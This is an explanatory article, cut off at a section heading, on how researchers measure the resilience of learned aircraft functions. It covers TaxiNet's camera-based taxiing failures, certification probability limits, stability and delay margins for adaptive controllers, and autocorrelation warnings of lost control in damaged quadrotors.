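# Measuring the resilience of AI-based aircraft functions to uncertainty and failure

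## What resilience means for a learned aircraft function

An AI-based aircraft function performs a task on board an aircraft, such as finding the runway in a camera image or steering along a taxiway, and its behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Engineers write conventional flight software as explicit rules. For a learned function, they instead gather examples, typically images paired with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the answers. Training makes some tasks possible that nobody knows how to write as rules, but it leaves open what the function will do when the camera picks up noise, the light is unlike anything in the examples, or a part breaks. Resilience is the usual word for the ability to cope with these problems, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure it. Their measures differ a good deal,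 mostly because they disagree about what resilience means.

A learned function is not necessarily autonomous. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), uses "autonomous" only for a system that achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority, with limited or no outside control. A network that only outlines the runway on a pilot's display has no such authority, and its errors could do less harm than if its output moved the aircraft.

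### A camera that steers an aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental system of that kind, developed by Boeing for a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A camera on the right wing points forward along the runway. For each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline, in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

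The controller can be very simple. In *SAVER* (2024), a paper about a toolbox for checking neural networks, it steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second by this rule:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the cross-track position in metres, θ the heading in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. If an aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the command is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1, which steers it about eight degrees back towards the line. If the network's position estimate is off by a metre, the command changes by 0.74 degrees.

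Nobody can read the network in the same way. The version in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), meant for an unmanned aircraft, has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It takes an image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 216,000 numbers, and outputs two numbers.

Sensing, steering and motion form a closed loop, a cycle in which each affects the next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how the TaxiNet network keeps receiving new images as the aircraft moves, and how its earlier estimates have helped determine where the aircraft is. A single bad estimate may do no harm, because the estimate from the next image can correct it, but errors that persist in one place can be harmful. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares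 the starting positions that lead to a safety violation when the aircraft uses the real network with those that do so under perfect vision. The network adds violations mainly near the left and right edges of the runway, where its position error is unusually high, so an aircraft that has already drifted gets worse guidance.

### Noise, unfamiliar conditions and broken parts

To simulate sensor noise, *SAVER* added random noise to every pixel of the reduced image that the network receives. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and 10 degrees askew, and had 100 metres, about 20 seconds, to come within 1 metre of the line. With the noise, it was less than 90% likely to do so. Dirt on the lens may well be harder to handle, because the error stays in the same place from one image to the next and the control loop cannot average it out.

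At long range, a small error in the image can cause a large error in an aircraft's estimated position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that locates the corners of a runway during the approach, when the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. For a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can put the position estimate off by hundreds of metres, particularly along the approach path.

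Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets in operation and its training data. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 runs in the X-Plane flight simulator, with the daylight hour, cloud, rain and starting position chosen at random. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because these runs could start up to 8 metres from it, the team tested whether the aircraft got within 1.5 metres in ten seconds and stayed there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

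TaxiNet's failures depended on the time of day and the aircraft's position on the runway. It consistently lost the centreline in the early morning but succeeded in almost every run in the late morning. When the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered off completely, because another runway crosses there and the markings disappear. On clear afternoons performance fluctuated because the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and the fluctuations vanished when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. The steering controller was not at fault, since every failed case passed when the team reran it with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates.

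That establishes where the network failed, but retraining gave better evidence of why. The team trained a new network on the same number of images, drawn from the whole range of conditions. Success rose to 82% and no longer depended on the time of day. Gaps in the original training images are therefore the most likely cause of the dawn failures. A variant that spread its training samples more evenly left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, though it still failed at the crossing.

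Component failure is more abrupt. If the camera goes dark, a network like TaxiNet's still turns the black image into two numbers, and the controller still steers by them unless engineers have added a runtime monitor, which checks the function during operation and can reject its output or trigger a fallback. The same fault can also give quite different scores depending on when the tester injects it. In the navigation task of *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026), a model with a working laser range scanner (LiDAR) reached its goal in 65.2% of runs when a sensor blackout began at the start, and in 87.6% when the blackout began after six seconds.

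Disturbances also combine. When the same researchers tested their models on surface textures missing from the training data, two conventional image networks scored 0%, with or without the scanner. The scanner raised the best model's score from 44.2% to 58.4% but lowered the score of another model, SmallWorld, from 26.8% to 7.4%, so a spare sensor does not help every model in unfamiliar surroundings.

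Attackers can also disturb the loop. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) lists malicious attacks as a separate class, alongside natural failures of hardware or software and unexpected inputs.

### Robustness, resilience and reliability

Robustness means keeping acceptable performance during a disturbance. Resilience is broader and covers withstanding a disturbance, limiting the loss of performance, and recovering. An aircraft that stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline throughout a low-sun taxi is robust to low sun. One that swings 3 metres wide at a runway crossing and returns to the line ten seconds later is not robust there, but it shows some resilience. Reliability is the probability that an item performs its function without failing, under specified conditions and for a specified time. A taxiing system could therefore be highly reliable in the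 late morning and very unreliable at dawn.

Authors do not keep to these meanings. Issue 02 of the concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines resilience narrowly as the ability to "continue to operate while an error or a fault has occurred", which does not require recovery. Under this definition, handling a dead camera would be a matter of resilience, while handling a low sun, where nothing has broken, would fall under robustness, which the agency defines as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. EASA (2026) has since put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment. Bagchi and colleagues use resilience for both, with "resilience by design" for withstanding perturbations and "resilience by reaction" for recovering after a failure.

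Fremont and colleagues define robustness differently, as how far a run was from breaking its requirement. If the limit is 1.5 metres and the aircraft never strays more than 1.1 metres, the robustness is 0.4. At the runway crossing, which broke the requirement, it was about −30. A reader comparing "robustness" across papers can easily end up comparing a distance in metres with a property of a network.

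The operational design domain, the declared set of conditions in which a function is meant to work, sets the boundary of "foreseeable conditions". For vision-based landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) requires runways with distinctive markings, a single runway within the approach cone, clear daylight and no adverse weather. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a collection of landing images, limits the approach to distances from 6,000 down to 280 metres before the landing threshold and to no more than 3 degrees to either side, which is about 314 metres at the farthest point.

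A function can meet unfamiliar data inside its domain. Fremont and colleagues drew their conditions from TaxiNet's normal operating regime, and nearly half the runs still failed. EASA's glossary uses "novelty" for data that satisfies every declared parameter but would fall outside the domain if a missing parameter were added. The runway crossing looks like an example, because the listed conditions cover time of day, cloud type and rainfall but not crossings.

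Interest in measuring resilience is fairly recent. *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, which Frost, Goebel and Celaya wrote for NASA in 2012, surveyed the existing metrics. Most of them graded how much a machine decides for itself. One US Air Force chart, for example, runs from 0 for a remotely piloted vehicle to 10 for a fully autonomous one. Such a grade doesn't measure how well the machine copes with a dead sensor. The closest the briefing comes to resilience is a 2007 study by D. A. Heley. The study's assessment tool at first could not capture whether a system keeps working towards its goal despite unpredicted events and degraded subsystems, which Heley called robustness and others would call resilience.

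Frost and colleagues also interviewed a few dozen people from industry, government and universities, many of whom named the reliability of sensors, communication and algorithms among the greatest risks. The briefing also describes an accident that involved no machine learning. In 1991 the engines of an SAS airliner ingested ice from the wings and began to surge. The pilots throttled one engine back, but an automatic system that the airline did not know about was raising the throttle as the aircraft climbed. Further surges destroyed both engines, and the crew crash-landed without loss of life. The automation apparently could not detect that its own action was making things worse.

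### One in a billion

The standard that a learned function would eventually have to meet is severe. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on system safety in transport aircraft, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Any such condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, about one in a billion, and no single failure may cause it. The limits are looser for lesser harm: about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. The class depends on the effect, so the same network could face a much stricter limit when it guides a landing than when it steers a slow taxi. (The Caravan in the running example is too small to count as a transport aircraft, and the billion serves here as the reference point.)

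The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷. Later they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure is therefore a limit for one failure condition, and the FAA warns that it is not a goal for accident rates. The agency also treats a calculated 10⁻⁹ as insufficient on its own if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Valentin and colleagues place the actual rate of fatal accidents within one or two orders of magnitude of the target. No test programme can run for a billion flight hours, so engineers have had to find indirect evidence.

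### Why a learned model fits neither customary kind of evidence

In 2026, Aerospace America, the AIAA's magazine, divided that evidence into two categories. One covers physical parts, which wear, corrode and crack, and fail more or less at random over operating time. Engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the rates. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰.

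Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. A failure rate per hour describes this poorly, so the industry controls how people develop the software. Developers write requirements, trace each piece of code back to one, and test and review the result. The FAA accepts this "development assurance" for systems with too many states to test exhaustively, and expects more rigour where an error would have worse consequences.

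A learned model resembles software in that it does not wear out and its failures recur. TaxiNet, for example, will keep failing at the same crossing. But software assurance depends on tracing behaviour to requirements, and nobody wrote a requirement for each of the model's two million parameters. Valentin and colleagues observe that assurance for a network often shrinks in practice to a score on held-out data, examples kept back from training. It is hard to tell from such a score whether a network has learned the geometry of a runway or relies on some accidental feature of the images. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already holds that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

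An overall failure rate is not enough to describe a learned function, because it depends on the conditions in which the function is used. The rate is the sum, over all conditions, of the share of operations in each condition multiplied by the chance of failing there. Suppose a network failed on every taxi at dawn and never at any other time. The same network would have a failure rate of 1% for an operator with 1% of its departures at dawn, and 30% for an operator with 30%. TaxiNet's 55.2% figure also depends on the mix of hours, clouds and positions that Fremont and colleagues chose. Duplication helps less than it does with hardware, too. Two copies of one network will make the same mistake when the same shadow is in view, and the FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

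A failure rate still seems valid if someone knows how often each condition occurs. The magazine's complaint is that a rate over time does not show where the model will fail, which is a weaker claim than that no rate exists. The randomness now comes from the weather, the airport and the timetable rather than from the part, so anyone who uses the rate has to defend a description of all three.

Six views of resilience address what the two ledgers lack, and each would assess the taxiing aircraft differently. Control engineers would measure how close the steering loop is to losing control, for instance by finding how much extra delay it can tolerate. Researchers who study disruption would record how far the aircraft strays after a fault and how long it takes to come back. Specialists in formal verification would prove how much the image can change before the network's estimate moves too far. Those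 who work on assurance measures would estimate the probability that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres throughout the run. Others would test whether the system detects when its estimate is wrong. Regulators would ask for a body of evidence rather than rely on any one of these results.

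## Measuring distance from loss of control

Control engineers consider an aircraft resilient if it is far from instability. An aircraft under feedback control is stable if small deviations die away. When a gust lifts the nose by a degree, for example, each correction leaves a smaller error than the last. In an unstable feedback loop, the corrections make the error grow. A taxiing aircraft would swing a little left of the centreline, then further right, and so on until it ran off the runway. A stability margin measures how much the loop can change before deviations start to grow.

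The argument for measuring this distance is that nobody can list every disturbance in advance. Ice on a wing, a worn actuator and an overloaded processor are very different faults, but they affect the control loop largely by making its response stronger, weaker or later. An aircraft with enough margin in the strength and timing of that response can survive faults that nobody anticipated. Certifiers also know these margins well. *Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, an August 2009 NASA paper by Nguyen, Ishihara and colleagues, notes that certification requirements for flight control, such as the specification MIL-F-9490D, are often expressed as gain and phase margins.

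### Gain, phase and delay

The gain margin is the factor by which a control loop's gain, the strength of its response, can rise before the loop becomes unstable. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a weight on a damped spring, which a slow actuator pushes back towards its resting point. The controller commands a force equal to the displacement multiplied by the gain. With the paper's parameter values, the system becomes unstable once the gain exceeds 4.59, so a controller with a gain of 1.5 has a gain margin of about 3.1, and one with a gain of 3 has a margin of about 1.5.

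A neural network in the loop can change the gain even if the controller stays the same. The Caravan's steering rule commands 0.74 degrees for each metre of estimated error. If the network's estimate grows by 1.2 metres for every metre the aircraft moves, the command grows by 0.89 degrees per metre moved, a 20% rise in the gain from position to steering.

The phase margin is how much more the correction could lag before an oscillation sustains itself. Suppose the aircraft weaves from side to side. The correction lags behind the error, and the faster the weaving, the larger the share of the cycle this lag takes up. At half a cycle, or 180 degrees, a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. If the signal also comes back round the loop at full strength, the oscillation sustains itself. Engineers therefore measure the phase margin at the crossover frequency, where the signal returns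 at exactly the strength it started with. The margin is the difference between the lag at that frequency and 180 degrees.

Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives the time-delay margin:

delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency (in radians per second)

A phase margin of 45 degrees is 0.785 radians. At a crossover of 5 radians per second, the loop can tolerate 0.785 / 5, or about 0.157 seconds, of extra delay. With the same phase margin and a crossover of 10 radians per second, it can tolerate only about 0.079 seconds. This limit matters for camera-based functions because exposing the image and running it through a large network both add delay.

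For very simple systems the delay margin has an exact formula. Nguyen and colleagues take a single variable x that obeys dx/dt = ax + bu, with the control u = −kx. To find the limit, they look for the delay at which x oscillates for ever without growing or shrinking, and obtain

delay margin = arccos(a/bk) / √(b²k² − a²)

With a = 1 and bk = 2, the margin is 0.604 seconds. Doubling the gain, so that bk = 4, cuts it to 0.34 seconds. Common approximations are inaccurate even in this example. For bk = 2, one gives 0.5 seconds and another 0.167, which are both on the safe side, but the widely used Padé approximation gives 0.667, a delay at which the loop is already unstable.

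Stability margins do not measure constant errors, which matter a great deal for learned perception. Suppose TaxiNet always estimated the aircraft's position as one metre too far to the right. The loop's gain and timing would not change, so neither would the margins, but the aircraft would settle one metre to the left of the centreline. A constant error of two metres would put the aircraft outside Boeing's 1.5-metre limit even though the loop remained stable.

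### Controllers that learn in flight

TaxiNet's parameters stop changing once training ends. The network is nonlinear, but an engineer can work out how its estimate responds to small movements around a given position and compute margins there. Adaptive flight controllers are harder to analyse because they keep changing during flight.

Such a controller compares the aircraft with a reference model, a set of equations for how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot. If a wing loses its tip, the aircraft stops responding like the model, and the controller adjusts its own parameters to close the gap. Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar, in *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, use a neural network for this purpose. Its output and its learning rule are

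u = WᵀΦ(x)

dW/dt = −ΓΦ(x)eᵀPb

Here Φ(x) is a list of fixed functions of the aircraft's state, W holds the weights that the controller adjusts, e is the tracking error together with its running total, and P and b are fixed matrices. The adaptive gain Γ sets how fast the weights change. In effect, the network trains on the aircraft's tracking errors as they happen.

Other controllers from the same NASA programme learn in flight without a typical neural network. *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control* (Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues) simulates a conventional adaptive law. *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies* (Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues) builds Φ from flight variables such as roll rate and angle of attack, instead of the bell-shaped or S-shaped functions usually found in a neural network. All of these controllers have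 the same difficulty with stability because they all adjust weights from measured errors.

A phase margin is meaningful only if the loop's response to a sine wave scales in proportion to the wave's amplitude and does not change over time. An adaptive controller meets neither condition because its weights depend on the errors it has encountered so far. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, an adaptive system as a whole cannot have a phase margin. Stepanyan and colleagues prove that it does have a gain margin, equal to that of its reference model, provided that some setting of the weights would reproduce the model exactly. But changing the gain in the control channel has the same effect as changing the adaptation rate, so this margin does not mean what it does for a fixed controller.

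An obvious remedy is to freeze the weights at one instant and compute the margins of the resulting fixed system. This is sound once the pilot has switched adaptation off, or once the weights have settled. While they are still moving it can go badly wrong, as a standard counterexample from mathematics shows:

dx/dt = (−1 + 1.5 cos²t)x + (1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)y

dy/dt = (−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)x + (−1 + 1.5 sin²t)y

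With the coefficients frozen at any moment, deviations shrink at a rate of 0.25 per second. When the coefficients vary with time as written, some deviations grow at a rate of 0.5 per second, so the system is unstable even though every frozen version of it is stable.

How often this happens in real aircraft is less clear. Stepanyan and colleagues write that linearised and frozen-time methods "cannot be effective" for controllers that move quickly between operating conditions, but they report no test of this. Nguyen and colleagues, however, accept an approximate phase margin over a short period, arguing that conventional flight controllers, which switch gains with speed and altitude, are not strictly linear either. They also reported that, as of 2009, no standard tool existed for analysing the stability margins of adaptive control.

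### NASA's replacements for the classical margins

The papers come from NASA's Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which aimed to keep damaged aircraft flyable. The project's most direct measure was the time-delay margin, which engineers find by simulating the aircraft and lengthening a delay in the control signal until the aircraft is on the verge of instability. Stepanyan and colleagues suggest stopping when, for example, the response is twice as large as it is without the delay. The procedure works for any controller, but it takes many simulations. Nguyen and colleagues did not think simulation alone would be enough for acceptance, but the analytical alternatives were poor. For a simple adaptive system, one earlier method gave a margin that differed from the simulated one by a factor of at least a thousand.

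Stepanyan and colleagues included the delay margin in a set of twelve metrics. Some measure how far the aircraft departs from its reference model, at the worst moment and in total over the flight. Others do the same for the control signal, or measure structural loads or unwanted coupling between pitch and roll. They tested several of these metrics on a simulated transport aircraft that had lost the outer 26% of its left wing. Raising the adaptation rate from 50 to 200 cut the delay margin from 0.199 to 0.090 seconds and increased the control signal's largest departure, from 30% to 44% of the ideal signal's peak.

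A further run suggests why tracking accuracy cannot stand in for a stability margin. With 70 milliseconds of delay in the loop, the fast-adapting controller followed its reference more closely over the whole flight than the slow one did (a normalised total error of 0.53 against 0.71). However, it could tolerate only another 20 milliseconds of delay before losing control, against 129 for the slow one.

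The team calls its metrics model-independent because calculating them requires only the aircraft's input and output signals, whatever the controller. But the reference model for each damage case uses the exact aerodynamic and mass properties of the damaged aircraft, which nobody on board would know just after part of the wing came off. The metrics are therefore better suited to comparing controllers in a simulator than to monitoring one in flight.

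Bounded linear stability analysis is an attempt to calculate a margin while the controller is still adapting. Over a short window, it replaces the nonlinear learning rule with a linear one that bounds it. The replacement depends on α₀, the average of ΦᵀΦ over the window, which reflects how strongly the flight is exciting the network. The loop then has a transfer function, a formula for how it responds at each frequency:

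G(s) = [k₁s² + (k₂ + Γα₀p₂₂)s + Γα₀p₁₂] / s³

Here k₁ and k₂ are the gains of the ordinary controller, and p₁₂ and p₂₂ are entries of the matrix P. The flight computer has or can measure every term except the adaptive gain Γ, so it can solve for the Γ that gives a chosen phase margin, use it in the next window and repeat. Bakhtiari-Nejad and colleagues call this metrics-driven adaptation. They tried it on a simulated transport aircraft with 25% of the left wing missing, using windows of 0.65 seconds and a target phase margin of 45 degrees.

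| | Fixed adaptive gain of 1,000 | Adjusted adaptive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated phase margin | 21.5° | 45° |
| Estimated delay margin | 0.04 s | 0.16 s |
| Delay the simulated aircraft could bear | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |

Dividing the phase margins by the delay margins gives crossover frequencies of about 9 radians per second for the fixed gain and 5 for the adjusted one. The fixed gain, which learns faster, has half the phase margin, and its higher crossover frequency means that a given phase margin tolerates less delay. Adjusting the gain made tracking worse in roll and yaw, mostly at the start.

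Both estimates erred on the safe side, but two cases cannot prove that the method is reliable, as the team concluded. The team adjusted only the pitch axis. The formula also assumes that the controller has already matched the aircraft to its reference model, which is least true just after the damage, when the margin matters most.

Campbell and colleagues used the delay margin as a common measure for seven adaptive controllers. They gave all seven the same baseline controller and the same functions Φ, and tuned them to a fixed time-delay metric on an undamaged aircraft, so that no design would look robust merely because it was set to adapt slowly. Their simulator used wind-tunnel data, while the controller's internal model came from a separate numerical code. This avoided a common flaw in such studies, where the controller contains the same model that drives the simulator.

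One of the seven was L1 adaptive control, which adapts very fast but filters the adaptive signal before it reaches the control surfaces, so that rapid changes in the signal do not shake the aircraft. The filter represents how much of the uncertainty the controls can effectively cancel, and the controller compares the aircraft's response with a predicted one that allows for the rest. Tuning such a controller to a delay metric does not guarantee a smooth flight, because a delay margin measures how much delay it would take for oscillations to start growing without limit and does not limit the size of steady oscillations.

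### Reading lost stability from flight data

All these methods depend on a model or simulation of the aircraft, which damage can make wrong. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), a group led from Delft University of Technology, instead look for the loss of stability in the flight data. They rely on critical slowing down, an effect that ecologists use to anticipate the collapse of ecosystems. As a system approaches instability, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Recovery here means the fading of tiny deviations that are always present, rather than the return to normal after a failure.

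In the spring example, a small disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in about 2.7 seconds when the control constant is 0.5. When the constant is 3, this takes nearly 12 seconds, although the system is still stable. Van Beers and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of four settings and found that as the constant increased, the lag-1 autocorrelation rose and the disk margin, which combines gain and phase, shrank. The new indicator and the classical margin therefore agree on the direction of change, at least in a simple linear system.

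Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how closely each sample of a signal resembles the one before it. If half of a deviation remains at the next sample, the value is 0.5, and the deviation falls below a tenth of its original size within four samples. If 90% remains, the value is 0.9 and the same fall takes 22 samples, while at a value of 1 the deviation never fades.

To compute it, an engineer has to make several choices, and the September 2026 paper on resilience indicators offers rules for them.

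The signal should come from the controller's output or from the actuators, because instability in the control loop shows up in its corrections. For a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, van Beers and colleagues use the measured speed of each rotor.

Next comes detrending, which removes the slow corrections of normal flight. The engineer subtracts a moving average of the last D samples, with

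D ≤ Fₛ / (4Fₘ)

Fₛ is the number of samples per second, and Fₘ is the frequency above which the corrections could become a problem. With 500 samples per second and an Fₘ of about 20 cycles per second, D is 6.

Finally, the engineer correlates the detrended signal with a copy of itself shifted by one sample, over a sliding window of at least 8D samples (here 48 samples, or just under a tenth of a second). A longer window makes lasting changes easier to see but is more likely to miss brief excursions.

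These are rules of thumb, and the group's earlier work departs from them. For one drone, a paper from July 2026 averaged over 25 samples and correlated over only 50, a quarter of the recommended window, and still detected every loss of control. But the settings do change the values, so a reading of 0.8 is hard to interpret without them. The sampling rate also affects the values. At 500 samples per second, a steady oscillation of 20 cycles per second has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.97, but an oscillation of 100 cycles per second has one of only 0.31. The autocorrelation might therefore never come near 1 for an aircraft on the edge of a very fast oscillation.

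### A pendulum on a cart

The September paper first tests the indicator on a simulated pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. The controller plans each push by simulating the next 0.8 seconds, but its internal model leaves out the motor's lag. In one experiment the team multiplied the tipping effect of gravity on the pole. In another they made the cart lighter, so the system reacted faster than the controller could follow. They ran each setting 100 times with different sensor noise and counted how often the pole fell.

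| Setting | Runs in which the pole fell | Mean angle error (radians) | Median lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping effect × 0.5 | 0% | 0.0029 | 0.73 |
| Tipping effect × 1 (normal) | 0% | 0.0024 | 0.74 |
| Tipping effect × 2 | 0% | 0.0028 | 0.79 |
| Tipping effect × 2.5 | 0% | 0.0103 | 0.83 |
| Tipping effect × 3 | 98% | 0.544 | – |
| Cart of 3 kg | 0% | 0.0028 | 0.70 |
| Cart of 2 kg (normal) | 0% | 0.0028 | 0.71 |
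| Cart of 1 kg | 0% | 0.0029 | 0.75 |
| Cart of 0.2 kg | 1% | 0.0184 | 0.79 |
| Cart of 0.1 kg | 100% | 2.821 | – |

The best evidence for the indicator is in the row where the tipping effect has doubled. The pole stands as straight as it did at half the normal effect, so its angle shows no problem, but the autocorrelation has already risen from 0.73 to 0.79.

The same table shows how hard it would be to set an alarm threshold for the indicator. The normal system has a value of 0.74 in one experiment and 0.71 in the other, and the main difference in set-up is that the first starts with the cart 10 centimetres out of place. This difference of 0.03 is more than half of the rise in the indicator from a 3 kg cart to a 1 kg cart. At a value of 0.79, the pole never fell in one experiment and fell once in the other, where a further halving of the cart's mass made it fall every time. The indicator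 ranks versions of one system fairly well under one set of conditions, but it does not give a distance from loss of control that an engineer could apply to other situations.

### Weak rotors and damaged propellers

The team then simulated a quadrotor in which one rotor lost 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its thrust at a given speed. The drone hovered stably at every level of thrust loss. It lost control in every figure-eight flight at 80% loss, and in every figure-eight and spiral flight at 90%. Even in hover, autocorrelation rose with the severity of the fault. If this holds for real aircraft, a short hover before a mission could reveal a weakness that would otherwise appear only in a hard turn.

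For the real flights, the team cut pieces off the propeller blades of the rear left rotor. They estimated the loss of thrust from how much faster the rotor had to turn to keep the drone hovering. They compared flights without damage to flights with thrust losses of about 14.5% and 21.5%. At each level, the drone made five hovering flights and five figure-eight flights at 2.5 metres per second.

At a loss of 21.5%, three of the five figure-eight flights ended in a crash, and in the other two the drone repeatedly shot upwards out of control (a flyaway). The autocorrelation in hover was clearly higher at this level than for the healthy drone, so there was a warning before the hard manoeuvre. At 14.5%, there was no apparent difference from the healthy drone in hover, only in the figure-eight, which the drone could still fly well.

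Van Beers and colleagues conclude that relaxed flight is enough to show whether demanding flight is a concern. Their results support this for the severe damage but not for the mild damage, and the sample was small, with five flights per condition.

The flights also support the simulation less than the similar pattern suggests. The simulated drone hovered after losing 90% of one rotor's thrust, while the real one lost control of its figure-eight at 21.5%. To make up for a 90% loss, the rotor would have to turn about 3.2 times as fast as normal. The team attributes the difference between simulation and flight to vibration from the damaged blades, which the simulator leaves out. The figure-eights also differed in size and speed. The indicator may therefore be responding partly to vibration in flight and to a weaker rotor in simulation.

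In July 2026 the group reported a much larger set of flights in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. For *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) flew an autonomous quadrotor 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% of one propeller's blade tips missing. These percentages describe damage to the blade and are not comparable with the thrust losses above. At 15% damage the drone occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at 30% it could not fly stably.

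For each flight, the team took the median autocorrelation of each rotor. A median from the drone with 10% damage was higher than one from the healthy drone 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. At 15% damage, this rose to 76%. The trend is convincing, but a single median would be an unreliable warning of mild damage. The reported p-values, below 0.001 at both damage levels, probably overstate the certainty because the analysis treats the four rotors of one flight as independent, although they share a controller and an airframe.

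Damage to a rear propeller raised the autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, most likely because the battery sits towards the back and the rear rotors work harder. The rear left motor also ran 5°C hotter than the others. Few engineers would include such details in a model of the aircraft, which is the strongest reason for measuring stability in flight.

The choice of control software mattered even more. A similar quadrotor whose software relies less on the sensors that vibration disturbs could hover with 55% of a blade tip missing. A margin therefore depends on the whole control loop and can't be determined from the damaged part alone.

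### From a rising signal to a forecast

Another paper by the group, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), uses the indicator to estimate the time left before loss of control. It analyses 91 real losses of control on four quadrotors. Most came from a deliberate manoeuvre in which the drone spins at up to 2,000 degrees per second. The motors cannot keep up, and the resulting delay in effect uses up the drone's time-delay margin, so an oscillation in roll and pitch grows until the drone tips over.

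The method compares recent autocorrelation values with those from healthy flight and those expected near loss of control, using several windows at once, such as the last 300, 500 and 750 samples. As the drone approaches loss of control, the shortest window fills with abnormal values first and the longest one last. The method uses the time between the first detections to estimate when the longest window will also detect the problem, and treats that time as the moment control is lost. The forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds ahead, and averaged about 0.44 seconds on the smallest drone. That is too little time for a person to react, but enough for a flight computer that updates thousands of times a second.

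The forecaster needs no recordings of crashes, which are dangerous and expensive to collect. For one drone, the team assumed that values near loss of control would lie between 0.9 and 1. The forecaster detected all 34 losses of control, slightly later than a version that used real crash data. It also raised false alarms in two of the 11 normal flights, which is a high rate for a system that might abort a mission.

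The team then applied the forecaster to two other quadrotors, and it detected all eight of their flyaways. The paper slightly overstates the result by describing it as working without any re-tuning. The team used each drone's own healthy flights as its baseline, and for one drone they changed the detrending and correlation windows.

### Faults and surroundings that give no warning

Critical slowing down can warn of loss of control only when the aircraft approaches instability gradually, as when a propeller wears, a structure loosens or a fault spreads. It cannot warn of a collision or a sudden breakage, because the aircraft is healthy at one sample and out of control a few samples later. Many failures of learned perception look more like these sudden failures. For example, TaxiNet lost the centreline where another runway crossed its own, and the steering need not have become slower to correct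 disturbances before the crossing.

The indicator also describes stability only around the current flight condition, which is why the drone with mild damage looked healthy in hover. In the PNAS flights, wind from a strong fan raised the autocorrelation by itself, and van Beers and colleagues found this hard to distinguish from the effect of 10% damage, although 15% damage still stood out. Because the reading has to be compared with a healthy baseline, a drone that left the factory close to instability would pass as normal. Even a correct warning does not identify the cause of the problem or how to fix it.

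None of the controllers in the September paper had learned from data, which is the main gap for AI-based functions. The pendulum's controller optimised over an explicit model, and the quadrotors used a conventional method that computes corrections from measured accelerations. The theory does not depend on how a controller got its rules, so the indicator may well work for a trained one. But an adaptive controller like NASA's changes the speed of its own corrections as it learns, which would also shift the healthy baseline. The damaged transport that Stepanyan and colleagues simulated would make a good first test, since its delay margin is already known at adaptation rates of 50 and 200. If the indicator works, it should read higher at 200.

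## Measuring lost performance and recovery after a failure

A stability margin is little help after the camera fails or a rotor stops. Resilience engineers assume that such failures will happen however careful the design, so they measure how much performance the aircraft loses and how quickly it recovers. This suits learned functions because it needs only a record of performance over time, so engineers can use it without understanding the network. It also distinguishes a brief swing past Boeing's 1.5-metre limit from a run off the runway, which is far worse but counts the same in a pass-or-fail test.

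### The performance curve

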